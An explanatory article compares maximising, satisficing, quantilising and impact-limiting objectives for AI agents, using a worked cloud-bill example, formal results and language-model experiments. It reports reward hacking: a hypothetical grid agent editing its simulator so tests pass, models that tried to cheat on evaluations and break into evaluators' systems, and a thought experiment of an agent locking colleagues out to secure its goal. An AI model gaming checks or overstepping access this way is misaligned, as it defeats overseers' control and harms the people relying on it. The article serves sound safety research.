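# Satisficing, Quantilising and Impact-Limiting Objectives for AI Agents Compared with Global Maximisation

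## What do maximising, satisficing, quantilising and limiting impact tell an agent to do?

An AI agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions, usually to pursue a goal set by its designers or users. In most of the theory, the goal is a score and the agent's instruction is to take the available action that scores highest. An agent built to follow this instruction is a global maximiser. People rarely manage to write down everything they care about, so the score is nearly always an approximation, and an agent that is very good at raising it may do so in ways nobody wanted. Researchers have therefore studied weaker instructions. An agent can accept any action that is good enough (satisficing), choose at random from the better actions a person would ordinarily take (quantilising), lose points for the changes it makes to the world (an impact penalty),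 or take any action that improves on the current situation (local improvement).

Researchers disagree about whether the weaker instructions are safer, and about whether they still hold an agent back once it makes many decisions in a row or can build other agents. Moral philosophers have a similar-looking dispute about whether an act can be right, or deserve praise, if the person could have done something better. The word "satisficing" came to both debates from economics.

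### Actions, policies and scores

An action is one thing the agent can do at a given moment, and a policy is a complete plan for what it does in every situation it may meet. For example, deleting a backup this afternoon is an action, while "delete the oldest backup whenever the bill goes up" is a policy. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines a policy as a function that takes the states the agent has passed through and the actions it took in them, and gives a probability for each possible next action. The difference between actions and policies hardly matters for an agent that makes a single decision. For longer tasks, theorists often treat each whole policy as one large action. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) does this to apply a theory of single choices to video games.

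Since actions have uncertain results, the agent ranks them by expected score, which it calculates by multiplying the score of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A plan with an even chance of saving $40,000 or nothing has an expected saving of $20,000.

The agent works with a proxy score, which approximates what its designers want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use one function for the designer's real preferences over outcomes and another for the proxy that the agent optimises. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains a company's software. Its proxy might be the number of automated tests that the code passes, or a score from a model fitted to people's choices between pairs of outcomes. In both cases, the agent has no direct access to the designer's preferences.

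Carey writes the same gap as a sum. True performance is the explicit reward, which the agent has, plus an implicit reward, which it lacks. The implicit part can be positive, since a designer may forget to mention a benefit as easily as a cost. The safety worry concerns the costs, and a cost of an action that the proxy score leaves out is a hidden harm. When hidden harm is the only thing missing, the real worth of an action is simple to state:

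net value = proxy score − hidden harm

### The cloud bill

Suppose a company tells an agent to cut its cloud bill, which is what the company pays a provider to rent computers and storage. The agent will carry out one of five plans. Each plan's proxy score is its expected saving, and nobody has told the agent what backups are worth.

| Plan | Saving ($ thousands) | Base probability | Hidden harm ($ thousands) | Irreversible change (units) |
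|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: do nothing | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| B: remove idle machines | 20 | 0.40 | 0 | 1 |
| C: use cheaper storage | 35 | 0.20 | 0 | 2 |
| D: drop one backup copy | 50 | 0.099 | 10 | 10 |
| E: delete all backups | 90 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 500 |

The base probabilities are the probabilities that a trusted source, usually a human, would take each action. Together they make up the base distribution. If a thousand of the company's engineers were given the same instruction, three hundred would leave everything alone, four hundred would switch off idle machines, and one would delete every backup. In practice someone has to estimate these probabilities, often from recordings of people at work. For one simple driving game, Carey used 901 recorded runs by a human player. The units of irreversible change are an invented measure of how much a plan does that nobody can undo.

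Subtracting harm from saving gives net values of 0 for A, 20 for B, 35 for C, 40 for D and −910 for E. A manager who could see the whole table would pick D. The agent sees the savings but not the harm, and under some of the rules it also sees the base probabilities or the units of change.

### Maximising

The global maximiser takes whichever available action or policy has the highest expected score. Here that is E, which saves $90,000 but destroys something worth $1,000,000, so the company loses $910,000 overall. The agent is right about the savings. This sort of failure is usually called Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once someone pursues it hard as a target.

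SatisfIA, a research project on agents that do not maximise, defines a maximiser by how it decides. An agent is a maximiser only if its decision procedure takes in a function, searches for the action with the highest expected value (or something near it), and outputs that action. A function that an observer makes up afterwards to fit the behaviour does not count. If it did, everybody would be a maximiser. An engineer who picks B, for example, would have maximised the function that gives one point to B and none to anything else.

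### Satisficing

A satisficer accepts any action whose expected score meets a threshold. With the threshold at a saving of 30, plans C, D and E all qualify, and the rule doesn't specify which one the agent should take. The agent may take C or D, for a net value of 35 or 40, or it may take E.

Satisficing looks like a poor safety rule because it permits the worst plan on the list. This is partly because the economist Herbert Simon devised it for a different problem. His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* criticised the model of "economic man", who knows every option, can value every outcome and works out which option is best. Simon saw no evidence that people do these computations, or could, when a choice is at all complex. He proposed replacing them with a method that a creature with limited abilities can manage. For example, someone selling a house sets an acceptable price,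 say $15,000, and treats any offer that meets it as satisfactory and any lower offer as unsatisfactory. Simon called this threshold the aspiration level, a term he took from psychology.

Simon raised an objection in the same paper. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, but any sensible seller prefers the second. One reply is that offers tend to arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse the first before knowing whether the second will come. A person who examines options in sequence chooses the first satisfactory one. This can save a great deal of effort. In two chess positions, Simon looked for a clearly winning line instead of the best move, and cut roughly 10²⁴ legal continuations of sixteen moves to fewer than a hundred worth examining.

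Economists can treat this as maximisation by including the cost of searching, so that the search continues until another day of looking would cost more than it is likely to bring in. Simon did the calculation for the house in an appendix. The best price to hold out for today equals the sale price the seller can expect by refusing today and setting the best prices from tomorrow on. Calculating it requires close to complete information about the probabilities of all future offers, which real sellers do not have. They start high, watch what offers come in, and adjust. Aspirations rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce.

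The term "satisficing" comes from a second paper, published in 1956. Simon (1978) looked back at both papers in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, and named search and satisficing as the two central ideas. He allowed that in the long run a satisficer with adjustable aspirations might do as well as an optimiser, once the costs of search are counted. So satisficing was originally a response to the difficulty of finding the best option, not to any doubt about whether that option was good.

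Research on learning algorithms still mostly uses satisficing in this way. In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026) study an agent that has a limited number of trials to divide among options with unknown pay-offs and keeps exploring until one of them meets its target. They also point out that satisficing and optimising agree if the target lies halfway between the best option and the second best, because only the best one meets it. In the cloud bill example, a threshold of 70 has this effect because only E meets it.

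AI safety researchers adopted satisficing for a different reason. Taylor et al. (2016), a survey of open problems in AI alignment, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with suggesting that designers build agents to satisfice expected reward in Simon's sense. The survey's concern is a capable agent that may find the top-scoring plan with almost no effort. Its designers would rather it did not take that plan, because they distrust the score. Simon's seller had a good score, the price, but lacked information and time.

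With the change of purpose, search costs and the order of search no longer keep the agent modest, as they did for the original satisficer. Search costs don't stop it early, and it need not consider plans in order. An agent that checked the cloud plans from A to E and took the first to reach 30 would stop at C, but a fast program can consider all five at once, so no plan comes first. Taylor et al. remark that Bostrom's suggestion works well if the agent finds easy strategies before extreme ones, which it may not.

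One variant sets a maximum as well as a minimum. SatisfIA gives its agents "aspirations", which are target ranges that the agent must hit, whereas Simon's aspiration level was only a minimum. The project's example is a spacecraft that should, on average, be at a certain point in a week's time, with limits on its speed and on how far its position may vary. An aspiration to save between 30 and 60 on the cloud bill allows C and D but rules out E.

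### Quantilising

A quantiliser ranks actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and samples from that fraction in proportion to the base probabilities. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the idea in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's announcement post, *New paper*, presents quantilisation as a formal version of satisficing and describes the agent as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

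When q = 0.1, the agent works down from the plan with the highest savings until it has 0.1 of the base probability, taking 0.001 from E and 0.099 from D. Dividing each by 0.1 gives the agent's own probabilities, so it chooses D 99% of the time and E 1% of the time. "The top tenth" therefore means the top tenth of what the engineers would do, weighted by how often they would do it. If it meant the top tenth of the list of plans, the agent would be back at E, since a tenth of five plans is less than one plan.

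The cut-off usually falls partway through one plan's probability. In Carey's statement of the definition, that plan gets only the share needed to fill the fraction q. With q = 0.2, D and E together account for 0.1, so C supplies the other 0.1, although its full base probability is 0.2. The agent then takes C 50% of the time, D 49.5% and E 0.5%. At q = 1 it imitates the engineers, and as q shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximiser over the things an engineer might conceivably do.

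*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the reason for quantilising with a big heap of apples. If one apple is rotten, a random pick is very probably fine, even if nobody can tell which apple is bad. Taylor proved a formal version of this idea, which limits the agent's expected hidden harm to a multiple of the base distribution's.

### Limiting impact

Under an impact penalty, the agent subtracts a penalty from each action's score based on how much the action changes the world, then takes the action with the highest resulting score. The agent is still maximising, but it maximises the penalised score instead of the original one.

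At a charge of 1 (that is, $1,000) per unit of irreversible change, the scores become 0 for A, 19 for B, 33 for C, 40 for D and −410 for E, so the agent takes D. It needs no information about the value of backups to make this choice. This is useful because designers cannot list in advance every harm they want to rule out. Taylor et al. give the example of a system that has to build a house for a homeless family and should understand, without being told, that it must not pull down the neighbours' houses for materials. The charge is only a proxy for harm, though. It happens to equal the hidden harm for D, but it is half the hidden harm for E.

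### Local improvement

The local improvement rule accepts any action that leaves things better than a baseline state of affairs. Formally, this is satisficing with the threshold set just above the baseline, but the threshold now has a meaning that an arbitrary figure like 30 lacks. In defining catastrophic performance, Marklund and colleagues take as their baseline the value that people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and use it to separate beneficial performance from detrimental. They object that much existing theory compares agents with the best possible result, since an agent can fall well short of that and still do good. Plan B's net value of 20, for example, is only half that of D, the best plan in the table, but it is still worth having.

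In the cloud bill example, suppose plan A is the baseline. If the rule compares plans by net value, it accepts B, C and D and rejects E. But the agent can compare them only by savings, and E also saves more than A, so the agent accepts all four.

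## When does maximising a flawed score end in catastrophe?

In the cloud bill example, the plan with the biggest saving also has the biggest hidden harm. The example is made up, so it doesn't show that the same would happen with real maximisers. There is a statistical reason to expect a mild form of this problem. Marklund and colleagues have proved a much stronger result, but its assumptions are open to dispute.

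### Choosing the top score also chooses error

Suppose a company has 100 equally valuable plans, and its estimate of each plan's value contains an independent error from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The company picks the plan with the highest estimate. Because the plans are equally valuable, this is the plan with the largest error.

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a general formula in which the winner's score exceeds its true value by σ × m on average, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and m is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, one for each plan. For three plans m is 0.85, in an example by the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler that the forum article *Optimizer's curse* reproduces. For 100 plans m is about 2.5, so the company should expect the winner to fall short of its score by about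 2.5 standard deviations. m grows slowly with the number of plans and is still only about 4.9 for a million.

The overestimate is smaller when some plans really are better than others, because a plan can then score highest by being good rather than by being overrated. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this in a correction to the paper that introduced the optimiser's curse.

So far the company has only been disappointed, since all 100 plans were worth the same and no other choice would have been better. Even if the plans differ, the top scorer still has the highest expected value as long as the true values also follow a bell curve and every score has an error of the same typical size. The company should just expect less from it than its score. If half the variation in the scores is error, for example, the company should halve each score's distance from the average, which leaves the ranking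 unchanged. The ranking changes only when some scores are less reliable than others, since an untried plan's score then needs a larger correction than a familiar one's. *Embedded Agency* describes this as apparently the easiest version of Goodhart's law to overcome, but warns that the right correction is often infeasible to compute.

An agent that accepts anything above a threshold, such as any measured improvement, also selects for error, even when it considers only one plan. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses a single harmful change, where the measurement error has a standard deviation equal to the harm. The change looks like an improvement about 16% of the time. When it does, the measurement overstates its effect by an average of about 1.53 times the harm, so a change that costs $10,000 appears on average to save about $5,000.

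### When the errors are large and rare

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Later writers have identified other mechanisms behind this besides selection for error. A score can be correlated with the goal among ordinary plans but not among extreme ones. An agent may also raise a measure that accompanied the goal without causing it, or other people may game the measure.

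The damage from maximising a flawed score depends heavily on how common very large errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) found, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, that the correlation between measure and goal fades very slowly when the gap between them follows a bell curve. If the gap follows a power law, under which extreme values are far more common, the correlation can turn negative, so that pushing the measure higher makes things worse. The paper also constructs a worst case in which the expected true value falls without limit, even though the errors average zero and their variance is fixed.

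*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that when two independent heavy-tailed quantities (ones prone to extreme values) add up to something very large, usually one of them is extreme and the other is ordinary. A score is the sum of true value and error, so if the errors have much heavier tails than the true values, an extremely high score is nearly always due to an extremely large error. The paper also covers milder flaws, under which hard optimisation still produces very good outcomes. The cloud bill has the dangerous kind of flaw, since four of its plans have a hidden harm of 10 or less and the fifth has a hidden harm of 1,000.

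### How much would a designer have to say?

These results take the pattern of errors as given. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues instead ask how much information a designer would have to put into a proxy score to make it safe for a very capable agent.

In the model, an environment gives the probability of each outcome under each policy. The designer's true reward assigns every outcome a number between −1 and 1. It is "consequentialist" only in the sense that it depends on the outcome and not on how the agent reached it. The designer writes the proxy without knowing the environment. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and takes the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much the proxy reveals about the true reward. If the designer sends the agent a fixed-length message, the message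 must be at least that many bits long.

They compare this agent with two ignorant ones:

- **Contemporary value** is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. Their example is a humanoid robot running an untrained neural network. It falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
- **Primordial value** is the best expected true reward from an agent that knows the environment perfectly but optimises a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. A superintelligent robot of this kind would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary function of its camera images.

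The analysis concerns situations where the contemporary value is far above the primordial value. Most policies lead to ordinary outcomes, while most conceivable outcomes look nothing like the world people want to live in. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the two values. A catastrophe in this sense need not be the worst possible outcome. At the highest threshold, anything worse than leaving the robot on the floor would count.

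Theorem 1 says that if the agent's expected true reward reaches the threshold, then

information in the proxy ≥ (1/p) × D

D depends on how far the threshold T lies above b, where b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of primordial performance. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability T and one that lands heads with probability b. When b is very small, D is roughly T × log₂(1/b), which grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome.

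The other factor, 1/p, arises because a safe outcome is no use if the agent can't bring it about. Each outcome has a probability that a capable agent aiming for it would succeed, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the largest of these probabilities. If p is one in a thousand, the designer needs something like a thousand safe outcomes on the list, because most will be unattainable.

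The first proof covers a simple case in which outcomes are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each is safe or unsafe independently of the others. The model of the environment sorts the outcomes at random into 1/p groups, then picks one group at random to be attainable. The agent takes the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest. Since the designer doesn't know which group will be picked, the proxy needs a good chance of ranking a safe outcome first in every group. This takes an average of D bits for each of the 1/p groups.

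Suppose one outcome in 1,024 is safe, the threshold is an even chance of safety, and one outcome in a thousand is attainable. In this simple case b is the fraction of safe outcomes, so D is about 4 bits and the proxy must carry at least 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes, about the length of a short email. If only one outcome in a billion is attainable, the minimum becomes 500 megabytes. The theorem therefore rules out a realistic objective only when the probabilities are very small.

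The paper argues that real tasks do have such small probabilities. Its example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. The proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because a sensor reading crosses a limit and the grid shuts itself down as a precaution. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces the outage count, and then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. The grid is now at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent taking random actions would be unlikely to get even one code change accepted, let alone do all of this.

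An outcome in this example is an entire future history of requests, data and logs. The authors suggest that specifying one might take terabytes, and that a sufficient contingency plan might need millions or billions of them. However, the terabytes are needed to describe a history completely. Identifying any one safe history may take far fewer bits, and would take nearly as many only if safe histories were extraordinarily rare.

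### Do the assumptions hold?

Theorem 1 assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Learning that a blackout on Monday is terrible would then tell us nothing about how bad a blackout on Tuesday would be. Human preferences clearly don't work this way, and the paper lists the assumption as a limitation.

Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into known clusters. Every outcome in a cluster has the same reward, and the clusters are independent of each other. The same bound holds, except that p is now the best chance of reaching some outcome in a given cluster. This change can shrink the bound, but the paper argues that the effect is limited because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all. If that is exactly true and each policy leads to a single certain outcome, reaching a cluster is no easier than reaching one of its members, and the bound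 doesn't shrink.

This reply is the weakest step in applying the theorems to real agents. It works for clusters of near-identical histories. But people also care about broad categories, such as whether the lights stay on, and a capable agent can nearly always find some way to keep them on. For a cluster like that, p is close to 1 and the multiplier has almost no effect. The bound is therefore enormous if human preferences divide the future into a vast number of small regions that are hard to reach, but trivial if they divide it into a few large ones. The paper leaves a fuller treatment of generalisation to future work.

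The theorems also assume that the true reward is independent of what the environment makes attainable, which is questionable for people whose preferences formed in the world they live in. They further assume that the agent knows its environment and fully optimises a proxy that never changes. According to the paper, a designer who keeps updating the proxy could do better, for instance by correcting the agent as it works or letting it ask questions.

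### A little optimisation helps

Theorem 3 (Goldilocks' Law) is about an agent that optimises less hard. The agent starts from a uniform random choice among the best uninformed policies and is penalised for moving away from that distribution. Developers use a penalty of the same form to keep a language model close to a reference model. A number λ sets the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent ignores the proxy, and as λ grows it comes closer to maximising the proxy over those policies.

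By the theorem, for any information budget, however small, there is some proxy within the budget and some λ above zero for which the agent beats the contemporary value. The only substantial condition is that the uninformed policies must sometimes differ in true worth. The proof uses a proxy made by shrinking the true reward and adding random noise. With this proxy, the expected true reward rises with λ at λ = 0, at a rate proportional to the variance in true worth among the policies, so the first small amount of pressure improves the expected result.

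The theorem proves that such a level exists but gives no method for finding it. It is also proved for a specially chosen proxy, whose errors are unrelated to the true reward, unlike those of a proxy whose designer forgot about backups.

In the cloud bill example, the useful range is narrow. The solution to the penalised problem is for the agent to choose each plan with probability proportional to base probability × e^(λ × saving), where the base probability comes from the engineers' base distribution.

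| λ | Chance of deleting all backups | Expected net value ($ thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 18.1 |
| 0.02 | 0.4% | 19.9 |
| 0.03 | 0.7% | 18.8 |
| 0.05 | 2.3% | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 25% | −199 |

The best setting, near 0.02, gains the company less than $2,000 over the engineers' ordinary behaviour. At five times that pressure, the company loses $199,000 on average. Expected savings rise all the way down the table, so a manager who watches only the savings cannot tell where to stop.

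### What present systems do

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. Marklund and colleagues accept that most examples in the earlier literature were benign. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the course. The researchers also accept that designers can usually patch an objective once they know about a failure, but argue that there are too many possible failures to patch one by one. This argument depends on the independence assumption, because if preferences generalise well, one patch can remove a whole region of bad outcomes. Patching also requires that people survive the first failure and are still able to fix it.

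Hard optimisation can also go very well. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of AI systems surprising their developers. Some are exploits, but another is Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, a move that broke the conventions of human play and helped win the game. AlphaGo's score was based on winning, which was also what its designers wanted, so there was no gap between score and goal to exploit. Because the collection consists of surprises, it can't show how often either kind of result occurs.

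A different objection is that trained systems may not be global maximisers. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divided the errors of several 2025 models into bias, which stays consistent across attempts, and variance, which changes between them. On multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and safety questions, the models' failures varied more between attempts the longer they reasoned or acted. The effect of model size was mixed. They also trained models of increasing size to imitate an optimiser, and found that bias fell faster than variance as size increased. On this evidence, failures of advanced systems might look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

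The paper drew heavy criticism. *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that a model with tiny errors could count as highly "incoherent" and still be very effective. In the comments, researchers behind the paper agreed that they had overstated some implications for alignment, but they defended the main result. A caveat in the paper itself matters more for the question here. The researchers believe that the objectives in their tasks had no serious flaw, but they worry that where an objective is poor, its flaws would come to dominate the error as models improve and the other sources of error shrink. Marklund and colleagues describe this situation.

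Objectives are often poor in practice. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute this to training that compresses many human concerns into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score. This explanation is a hypothesis, but the behaviour it tries to explain is common. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests. When a configuration mistake made one task impossible, a model tried to break into AISI's evaluation systems from an outside server. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, compared two related models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on identical tasks and found much more gaming in the one that had gone through reinforcement learning, which is training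 by trial and error on a score.

It is less clear that more capable models cheat more often. AISI found no clear trend. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from MIRI, which campaigns on AI risk, also calls the evidence on frequency mixed, but finds that the methods have become more sophisticated. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking. The attack was not benign, but it was far from a catastrophe in Marklund and colleagues' sense. AISI warns that each attempt at cheating could do more damage as models improve, so the harm could grow even if the rate of cheating does not.

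## Can an agent be told to stop at good enough?

If the damage comes from pushing a flawed score too far, a natural remedy is to tell the agent to stop once the score is good enough. At least four different rules for doing this are called satisficing or are closely related to it, and they lead to different plans for the cloud bill.

| Rule | What the agent does | Plan chosen | Net value ($ thousands) |
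|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | takes any plan with an expected saving of at least 30 | C, D or E | 35, 40 or −910 |
| Search | checks plans one by one and takes the first that reaches 30 | C, if it starts from A | 35 |
| Surest success | takes the plan most likely to save at least 30 | E | −910 |
| Target range | takes any plan with an expected saving between 30 and 60 | C or D | 35 or 40 |

### Choosing among acceptable plans

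C, D and E all pass the threshold, so another part of the program has to choose among them, and the outcome depends almost entirely on that part. If the program picks one of the three with equal probability, the expected net value is (35 + 40 − 910) ÷ 3, or about −278, which is worse for the company than leaving its bill alone. If the program weights them by how often engineers would choose them, it picks E only once in 300 times and the expected net value is 33.5. Both programs are satisficers with the same threshold. The weighted one is also a quantiliser with q = 0.3, because C, D and E together make up three tenths of the base distribution.

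The search rule determines a choice only once somebody has fixed the order of the plans. In a random order, C, D and E are equally likely to come up first, so the expected net value is again −278. An agent that considered the plans in order of their popularity among engineers would look at B, then A, then stop at C.

Search has a further problem when no option can meet the threshold. In the learning rule that Shinriki and colleagues analyse, the agent values each option by its share of past trials multiplied by its surplus or shortfall against the target. When every option falls short, every value is negative, and the agent ranks rarely tried options highest. An option that took up half the trials and fell 0.2 short gets −0.10, while one that took up a twentieth of the trials and fell equally short gets −0.01. The agent therefore keeps returning to whatever it has tried least and never settles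 on an option. In simulations, Shinriki and colleagues reduced the losses by adjusting the target in light of the evidence. The agent in that setting only wasted some trials, but an agent told to save $100,000 on the cloud bill, which none of the five plans can do, might look for plans that nobody has thought of.

### Why a cap does not end the pressure

A designer might try to remove the incentive for extreme plans by capping the score, so that any saving above 30 counts as 30. C, D and E would then tie if their savings were certain, but in practice the savings are uncertain and the plans no longer tie.

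Suppose each plan's actual saving follows a bell curve around its expected value, with a standard deviation of $10,000. The chance of saving at least $30,000 is 69% for C and 97.7% for D, while E has only about a one in a billion chance of falling short. An agent that maximises its chance of success therefore chooses E and deletes all the backups, because E's expected saving is furthest above the threshold. It does this even though it gets no credit for the extra money. Maximising the expected capped saving also leads it to choose E, since that figure is $28,000 for C, $29,900 for D and almost exactly $30,000 for E.

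Forbidding E would remove this plan but not the incentive behind it. The agent would take D and then try to reduce the remaining 2.3% chance of failure. A colleague might restore the backup copy, so the agent could lock colleagues out of the storage settings. The provider might raise its prices, so the agent could sign a long contract. It could then check the invoices again in case it had misread them. If the score counts only the chance of success, a one-in-a-million gain justifies any harm that the score leaves out, and an agent that can never be completely certain always has another such gain to pursue.

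A threshold that is too high also makes riskier options more attractive. With the threshold at 60 and E forbidden, D has a 16% chance of reaching it, while a riskier version of D with the same average saving but three times the spread has a 37% chance. Shinriki and colleagues point to a similar pattern in animals, which tend to prefer variable food sources when their expected intake is below what they need and reliable ones when it is above.

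The pressure ends if the agent also satisfices on the probability. Shinriki and colleagues describe a learning algorithm by Reverdy and colleagues that stops exploring once an option meets the threshold with a fixed probability. If the required probability is 95%, D is good enough and the agent gains nothing by locking anyone out. However, E is good enough too, so the agent again has several acceptable plans and no instruction for choosing between them.

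### What a target range adds

In this example, the target range excludes the most harmful plan because that plan saves an unusually large amount. But a plan that deleted half the backups and saved 55 would fall inside the range.

The range also has to apply to the right quantity. An agent that tosses a coin between doing nothing and deleting every backup has an expected saving of 45, which is inside the range, but an expected net value of −455. A limit on the spread of outcomes, like the one in the spacecraft task described earlier, would rule out this gamble. The agent should not maximise its chance of landing in the range either. With the same uncertainty as before, D lands there 82% of the time, and the agent could raise that figure by taking control of anything that might push spending up or down.

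Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research leads SatisfIA, the project behind the spacecraft example. Its members suspect that nobody will be able to write an objective that is safe to maximise, so they rule out maximising any function of the world's state or history. For example, they would ask a climate-managing system to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP.

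The project distinguishes its target ranges from satisficing by arguing that a satisficer still has a function on which more is better and just stops climbing early, so Goodhart's law still applies. The difference is real but smaller than this suggests. An agent with a two-sided range misses its target if it goes past the top, whereas a satisficer is indifferent between passing a threshold narrowly and passing it by a wide margin. But the range is still defined on some measure, which can leave out what matters. The GDP condition in the climate example has no upper limit, so it is an ordinary threshold.

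### Using the remaining freedom for safety

The more distinctive part of SatisfIA's design is how the agent chooses among acceptable actions. For a single decision, it uses a model of the world to predict what each action could lead to and compares those predictions with its aspiration. It then judges the actions by one or more safety criteria, picks out one or more that look fairly safe, and randomises among them. In a longer task, it also has to carry the aspiration forward from one decision to the next.

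Heitzig's reason for not leaving the choice to chance is that the unsafe ways of reaching a goal may not be rare. In the cloud bill example they make up one of the three plans above the threshold. The criteria are meant to work without any detailed account of human values. The project's examples are:

- how much the agent randomises its decisions;
- how much change it introduces into its environment;
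- how novel its behaviour is;
- how much capacity it has to alter the world drastically.

In the cloud bill example, the criteria for change and novelty both favour C over D. C makes 2 units of irreversible change against D's 10, and engineers choose it about twice as often. An agent guided by either criterion would take C for a net value of 35, which is $5,000 less than D's. It would still take C if the aspiration had no upper limit, because E makes 500 units of change. The criteria therefore protect against E in this example. The undemanding goal lets the agent choose among several options, whereas a maximiser must take E because it has the highest saving.

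Randomising an agent's choice makes it less likely to settle on the single worst plan, but this only helps if bad plans are scarce. Project members have considered letting an agent make its choice as random as its goal permits, measured by entropy, which is highest when every option is equally likely. They regard this as compatible with their ban on maximising because entropy here is a property of the agent's policy, not of the world. With a threshold of 30 and no other criterion, the most random choice is to pick among C, D and E with equal probability, which has an expected net value of −278.

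An agent that always took the action with the least measured change could also recreate the original problem, because it would be optimising a proxy for safety and might exploit whatever that proxy left out. Choosing at random among several fairly safe actions reduces this risk, but the agent will sometimes take an action that scores worse on safety.

Critics of the approach object that an agent can meet an acceptable goal in a harmful way. It might reach a saving of 45 by moving customer records to a cheap and poorly protected server. The saving is in range, engineers sometimes do this sort of thing, and moving the records back is easy. But the wrong people could read the records, and none of the four criteria measures that risk. A task with a fixed target can also be too large. An order for exactly a trillion paperclips does not ask the agent to maximise anything, but filling it would still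 interfere with a great many other people's plans.

Heitzig accepts the point about conflicting goals and says that aspirations may be necessary for safety but are not a complete plan. In his view, a system should refuse to make the trillion paperclips because the task foreseeably interferes with what other people want. For the most powerful systems, he suggests that some form of human jury might have to approve the plans. This division of labour is sensible, but it leaves the jury with the hardest part, which is recognising that a plan conflicts with human goals. The generic criteria were supposed to work without that knowledge.

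Another difficulty is that people may not want an agent that stops. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developing advanced AI in an economy devoted to endless growth amounts to training it to pursue growth. The paper proposes replacing optimisation with satisficing in the economy as well as in AI, guided by the "Doughnut", a model that gives the whole economy a target range with social needs as the floor and planetary boundaries as the ceiling. This argument depends on a disputed critique of economic growth, but a narrower version doesn't. A company that keeps every dollar its agent saves has an obvious reason to raise the upper limit of the agent's target.

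### Do language models keep a quantity in range?

SatisfIA's members want the decision procedure written by hand so that they can know its properties in advance. This excludes agents built as a single large neural network. A language model has no hand-written rule for stopping, so a user who wants it to keep something within limits has to ask. Experiments are needed to find out whether it then complies.

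*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps on each task. The tasks are based on homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps quantities such as temperature within healthy limits. In the simplest task, the model receives the level of a quantity in a simulated body and chooses how many potatoes to eat. Eating raises the level, random events push it up or down, and the reward is highest when the level is in a band around a target. A harder version has two independent levels, with unlimited food for both.

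A simple strategy works well in both versions, which is to make up any shortfall and, if a level is too high, to eat nothing and wait. With one level, both models mostly did this, and their rare failures did not involve runaway consumption. With two levels, they frequently drove one far above its target, often after a long stretch of correct behaviour. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets for about 40 steps, then began overfeeding the second, which finished 227 units too high. In another, it fed the second level 15 units when that level was already about 300 too high. It then gave 20, 25 and 30, and with a few interruptions kept increasing the portion to 325. The level finished 10,978 above its target of 100. The model was still doing part of the task correctly at the last step, when the first level was 6 units short and it supplied exactly 6.

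Two other tasks tested related kinds of restraint. In one, the model could harvest up to ten units per step, divided between two resources that each became less rewarding as it accumulated, so balancing them was best. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku split its harvest evenly at first, but from step 11 it put all ten units into the first resource and ended with 1,076 of one and 154 of the other. Telling the models that balance was beneficial helped considerably, but some runs still failed. In the other task, the model harvested a crop that grew back more slowly if little was left. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much, while GPT-4o mini let the crop build up and then took too little.

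Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe how often the models failed with words such as "frequently" but publish no failure rates, and with ten runs per model on each task, any rate would be rough. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add that some runs succeeded to the end and that models which went wrong usually did not recover. The reason given in the discussion below the post for not combining the results is that runs fail at different steps and on different objectives, so averaging them would hide the pattern. This is a good reason not to average the runs, but the failed ones could still be counted.

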